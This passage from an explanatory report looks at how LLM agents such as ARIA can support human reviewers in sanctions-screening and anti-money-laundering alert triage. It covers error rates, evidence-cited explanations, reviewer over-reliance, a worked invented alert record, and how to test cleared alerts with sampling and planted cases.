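In one fictional example, the customer is Khalid Sheikh Al-Maktoum and the listed person is "Al Maktum, Khalid S.", born in 1965 and sanctioned for financing terrorism. ARIA says it is assuming that the list reverses the name order, that "Sheikh" is a title and that the spellings are ordinary variants. It then asks the expert whether these variations are acceptable together and whether a year of birth is precise enough for such a serious listing. These questions are much more useful than ARIA's overall rating of "moderate to low", which combines doubt about the name with doubt about the policy.

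He et al. tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which 156 were true matches. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the percentages in the paper, for versions that used GPT-4o.

| Method | True matches missed, of 156 | Innocent customers wrongly matched, of 11,690 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o without ARIA | 46 | 4,046 |
| ARIA, up to 50 questions | 31 | 3,330 |
| ARIA, up to 500 questions | 21 | 2,560 |
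| ARIA, up to 1,000 questions | 17 | 2,308 |
| ARIA, no limit (3,121 questions) | 9 | 1,386 |

Asking experts reduced both kinds of error, but even with no limit on questions, ARIA missed 6% of the true matches and wrongly matched 12% of the innocent customers. A match at TikTok Pay usually prevents someone from opening an account. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better. The experts scored 100% on both measures, presumably because their decisions defined the right answers. If so, any listed person they missed would not count as an error.

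In the unlimited run, ARIA asked 3,121 questions, so it handled at least 8,725 cases without help. If the experts' answers settled all the cases they covered, the remaining 1,395 errors were all in cases that ARIA had rated "high" confidence, and about 16% of its high-confidence decisions were wrong.

The self-questioning helped only a little. With 100 questions to experts, removing it raised the number of missed matches from 26 to 29. Letting ARIA ask only for the right decision, not a rule or an explanation, raised the number to 32. These differences are small, but they suggest that what the experts answered mattered at least as much as how ARIA chose its questions.

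### Tying each claim to evidence

A reviewer must also be able to check the agent's reasons. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system for this, although it was tested on synthetic money-laundering alerts, not names. The system gives each policy extract, customer detail and transaction an identifier. The model must cite these identifiers for its claims and list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. Software then checks that every cited item exists and that the dates and amounts in the model's record match those items. If a check fails, the model must rewrite the record.

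A citation can be valid without having influenced the decision. To check for this, the system removes an important piece of evidence and runs the model again. If the model still cites it or gives the same explanation, its stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

| Measure | Model alone | With evidence | With evidence and removal tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
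| Sentences supported by their citation | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Explanation changes properly when evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Errors in numbers or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying labelled evidence. One in eight of the full system's sentences still lacked proper support, and the system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts. A simple rule escalated slightly more of the suspicious alerts (78%) but raised far more false alarms. Better documentation therefore does not guarantee that a system will find more suspicious alerts.

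Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which the model merely asserts, from a "receipt", which someone else can check against a stored file. In sanctions screening, the bank should keep a dated copy of what the agent read, not just a link to the current list, because the authorities may amend the entry.

### How reviewers respond to advice

The available compliance studies measure what investigators think of AI output, but not how many of its errors they catch. An investigator could like a clear explanation and still miss a false statement in it. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared lists of risk factors with explanations that traced a path through the evidence, and they preferred the traced paths. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI drafts of suspicious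 activity reports as 70% complete and estimated a time saving of 61%.

Evidence on how reviewers handle an AI's mistakes comes from other fields. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted reviewers had avoided. Overall, its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. The balance could be worse in sanctions screening, where a rare wrong clearance does far more harm than an unnecessary review.

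Longer explanations may make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions was about the same in all three groups. Their confidence rose slightly when the AI expressed high certainty and fell only slightly when the AI was wrong.

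Showing a confidence figure doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned over repeated trials to correct for a badly calibrated AI, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But this learning depends on finding out which answers were wrong, and a sanctions reviewer rarely hears about a missed match.

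A more promising approach is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the agent's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice raised people's confidence, but they did too little to verify the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds that people switched to an AI answer that differed from their own fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale. The analysis had only 27 participants, who were solving puzzles, and confident people can also reject good advice. Still, the earlier research summarised in *AI, Take the Wheel* also favours having people engage with the evidence before they decide, and showing them where the AI might fail.

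### A worked alert record

Suppose Iurii Gritsenko, an invented applicant, triggers an alert on an invented listed person called Yuriy Gritsenko. The agent could give the reviewer this comparison:

| Item | Customer | List entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in Latin letters | Iurii Gritsenko | Yuriy Gritsenko | Agrees, as a variant |
| Name in Cyrillic | Юрий Гриценко | Юрий Гриценко | Agrees |
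| Patronymic | Petrovich | Not given | Missing |
| Date of birth | 12 May 1968 | 1968 | Year agrees; day and month missing |
| Place of birth | Rostov-on-Don | Voronezh | Conflicts |
| Nationality | Russian | Russian | Agrees |
| Passport number | On file | Not given | Missing |
| Work | Shipyard engineer, employer not named | Director of a named shipyard | Industry agrees; employer missing |

Below it, the record would continue:

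- Sources: passport issued on 14 June 2019; application form dated 1 December 2026; sanctions list downloaded on 2 December 2026, with the entry last changed on 8 March 2023.
- Transliteration: Юрий becomes IURII under ICAO's passport table and Yuriy under the BGN/PCGN system. Гриценко becomes Gritsenko under both.
- Strongest evidence for a match: the same name in Cyrillic, the same year of birth and the same industry.
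- Strongest evidence against: different places of birth.
- Policy: no rule on whether a different place of birth is enough to clear an alert.
- What would settle it: the listed man's patronymic and full date of birth, possibly from the shipyard's entry in a company register. A different patronymic would almost certainly rule the customer out. If both details agreed, a match would be very likely.

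The agent's recommendation, to escalate, would appear only after the reviewer had recorded a view.

Many systems would show this alert as an "87% match", because the Latin spellings differ in two of their 15 characters. A reviewer could take that to mean an 87% chance that the customer is the listed man. The figure measures only spelling similarity, which it understates because the names are identical in Cyrillic. It also leaves out the conflicting birthplace and doesn't show the reviewer what to check next.

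Ordinary software can fill in the table, the sources and the transliteration, which gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. If other customers have the same Cyrillic name, the record should show how many of them there are, because a common name is weaker evidence of a match.

### Checking cleared alerts

Huyut concludes that humans need to review a model's clearances, not its escalations, because an escalated alert goes to a person anyway but a wrongly cleared one may never get another look.

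Before that review, software can compare the dates and block any clearance that contradicts the agent's findings. This would probably have prevented most of the models' misses in Huyut's experiment. With a record like Gritsenko's, the software could also block clearance if no identifier conflicts, if the passport numbers agree, or if the agent read an outdated copy of the list.

Many banks would then have someone review a random sample of the cleared alerts. This is a weak test for missed matches. If 1 in 10,000 cleared alerts is a true match, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 is

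1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

A 95% chance of finding a missed match would take a sample of about 30,000. If the bank finds no true match among 300 cleared alerts, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of missed matches is below about 1%. For 20,000 cleared alerts, that would allow 200 missed matches, ten times the number of listed customers at the hypothetical bank. Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If 5% of the agent's reasons contain a wrong date, a sample of 300 should include about 15 of them.

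To measure missed matches, the bank has to plant known matches among the ordinary alerts, using test customers based on real list entries. If the agent wrongly clears 2% of true matches, 300 planted cases should reveal about six mistakes, and the chance of seeing none is 0.2%. The bank needs a separate count for each script, because good results on Cyrillic names could hide poor ones on Arabic names.

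Planted cases can test reviewers too. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that check whether people notice mistakes in AI advice, using healthcare as its example. A bank could show its reviewers some wrong clearances with plausible reasons. If one reviewer caught 17 of 20, the estimated success rate would be 85%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the bank would need to combine results from several reviewers to get a useful figure. Telling reviewers afterwards which cases they missed would also give them feedback that real alerts rarely provide. Staff would need to remove the test customers before anyone froze an account or reported a match to the authorities.

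### Does flagging more doubt bring back the workload?

An agent that flags every doubt could escalate nearly everything. With no limit, ARIA asked enough questions to cover 26% of its cases, and Singh and colleagues tested separate cut-offs that sent 38% to people. At those rates, the invented bank's reviewers would get 5,300 to 7,700 of its 20,000 alerts. At €20 each, these reviews would cost €105,000 to €153,000, compared with €400,000 for reviewing every alert. That would preserve much of the saving but add substantial work. Fellegi and Sunter were similarly concerned about leaving too many pairs between their two thresholds.

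The bank can limit the reviewer's work by having the agent raise only doubts that could change the decision. For example, if the dates of birth are 20 years apart and the policy treats this as a conflict, nobody needs to work out whether two spellings represent the same surname.

Answering a specific question also takes less time than a full review. He and colleagues report that experts needed about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch, while ARIA averaged 0.41 minutes per case when it could ask unlimited questions. That average probably excludes time spent correcting ARIA's false matches. If staff spent 12 minutes rechecking each of the 1,533 people it matched, the average would rise to about two minutes, a sixth of the original time.

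Answers about policy can also save work on later cases. ARIA made 3,361 errors when it asked experts 50 questions. The best method that didn't consult experts, in which several models debated each case, made 3,579. Fifty answers could directly correct at most 50 cases, so reusing them probably explains part of the 218-error difference, although the two methods also differed in other ways. But a wrong answer can spread in the same way. If an expert carelessly accepts a different birthplace as grounds for clearing Gritsenko, the agent could apply that rule to every similar alert. A second person should therefore approve any answer that the agent will reuse as a rule.

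Under the earlier cost rule, a €20 review is worthwhile if the chance of a true match is at least 1 in 25,000. If the agent asks a question precise enough for an expert to answer for €5, the cut-off falls to 1 in 100,000. The objection is therefore strongest against an agent that reports only "moderate confidence", because the reviewer then has to investigate the whole case to find out what the agent is unsure about.
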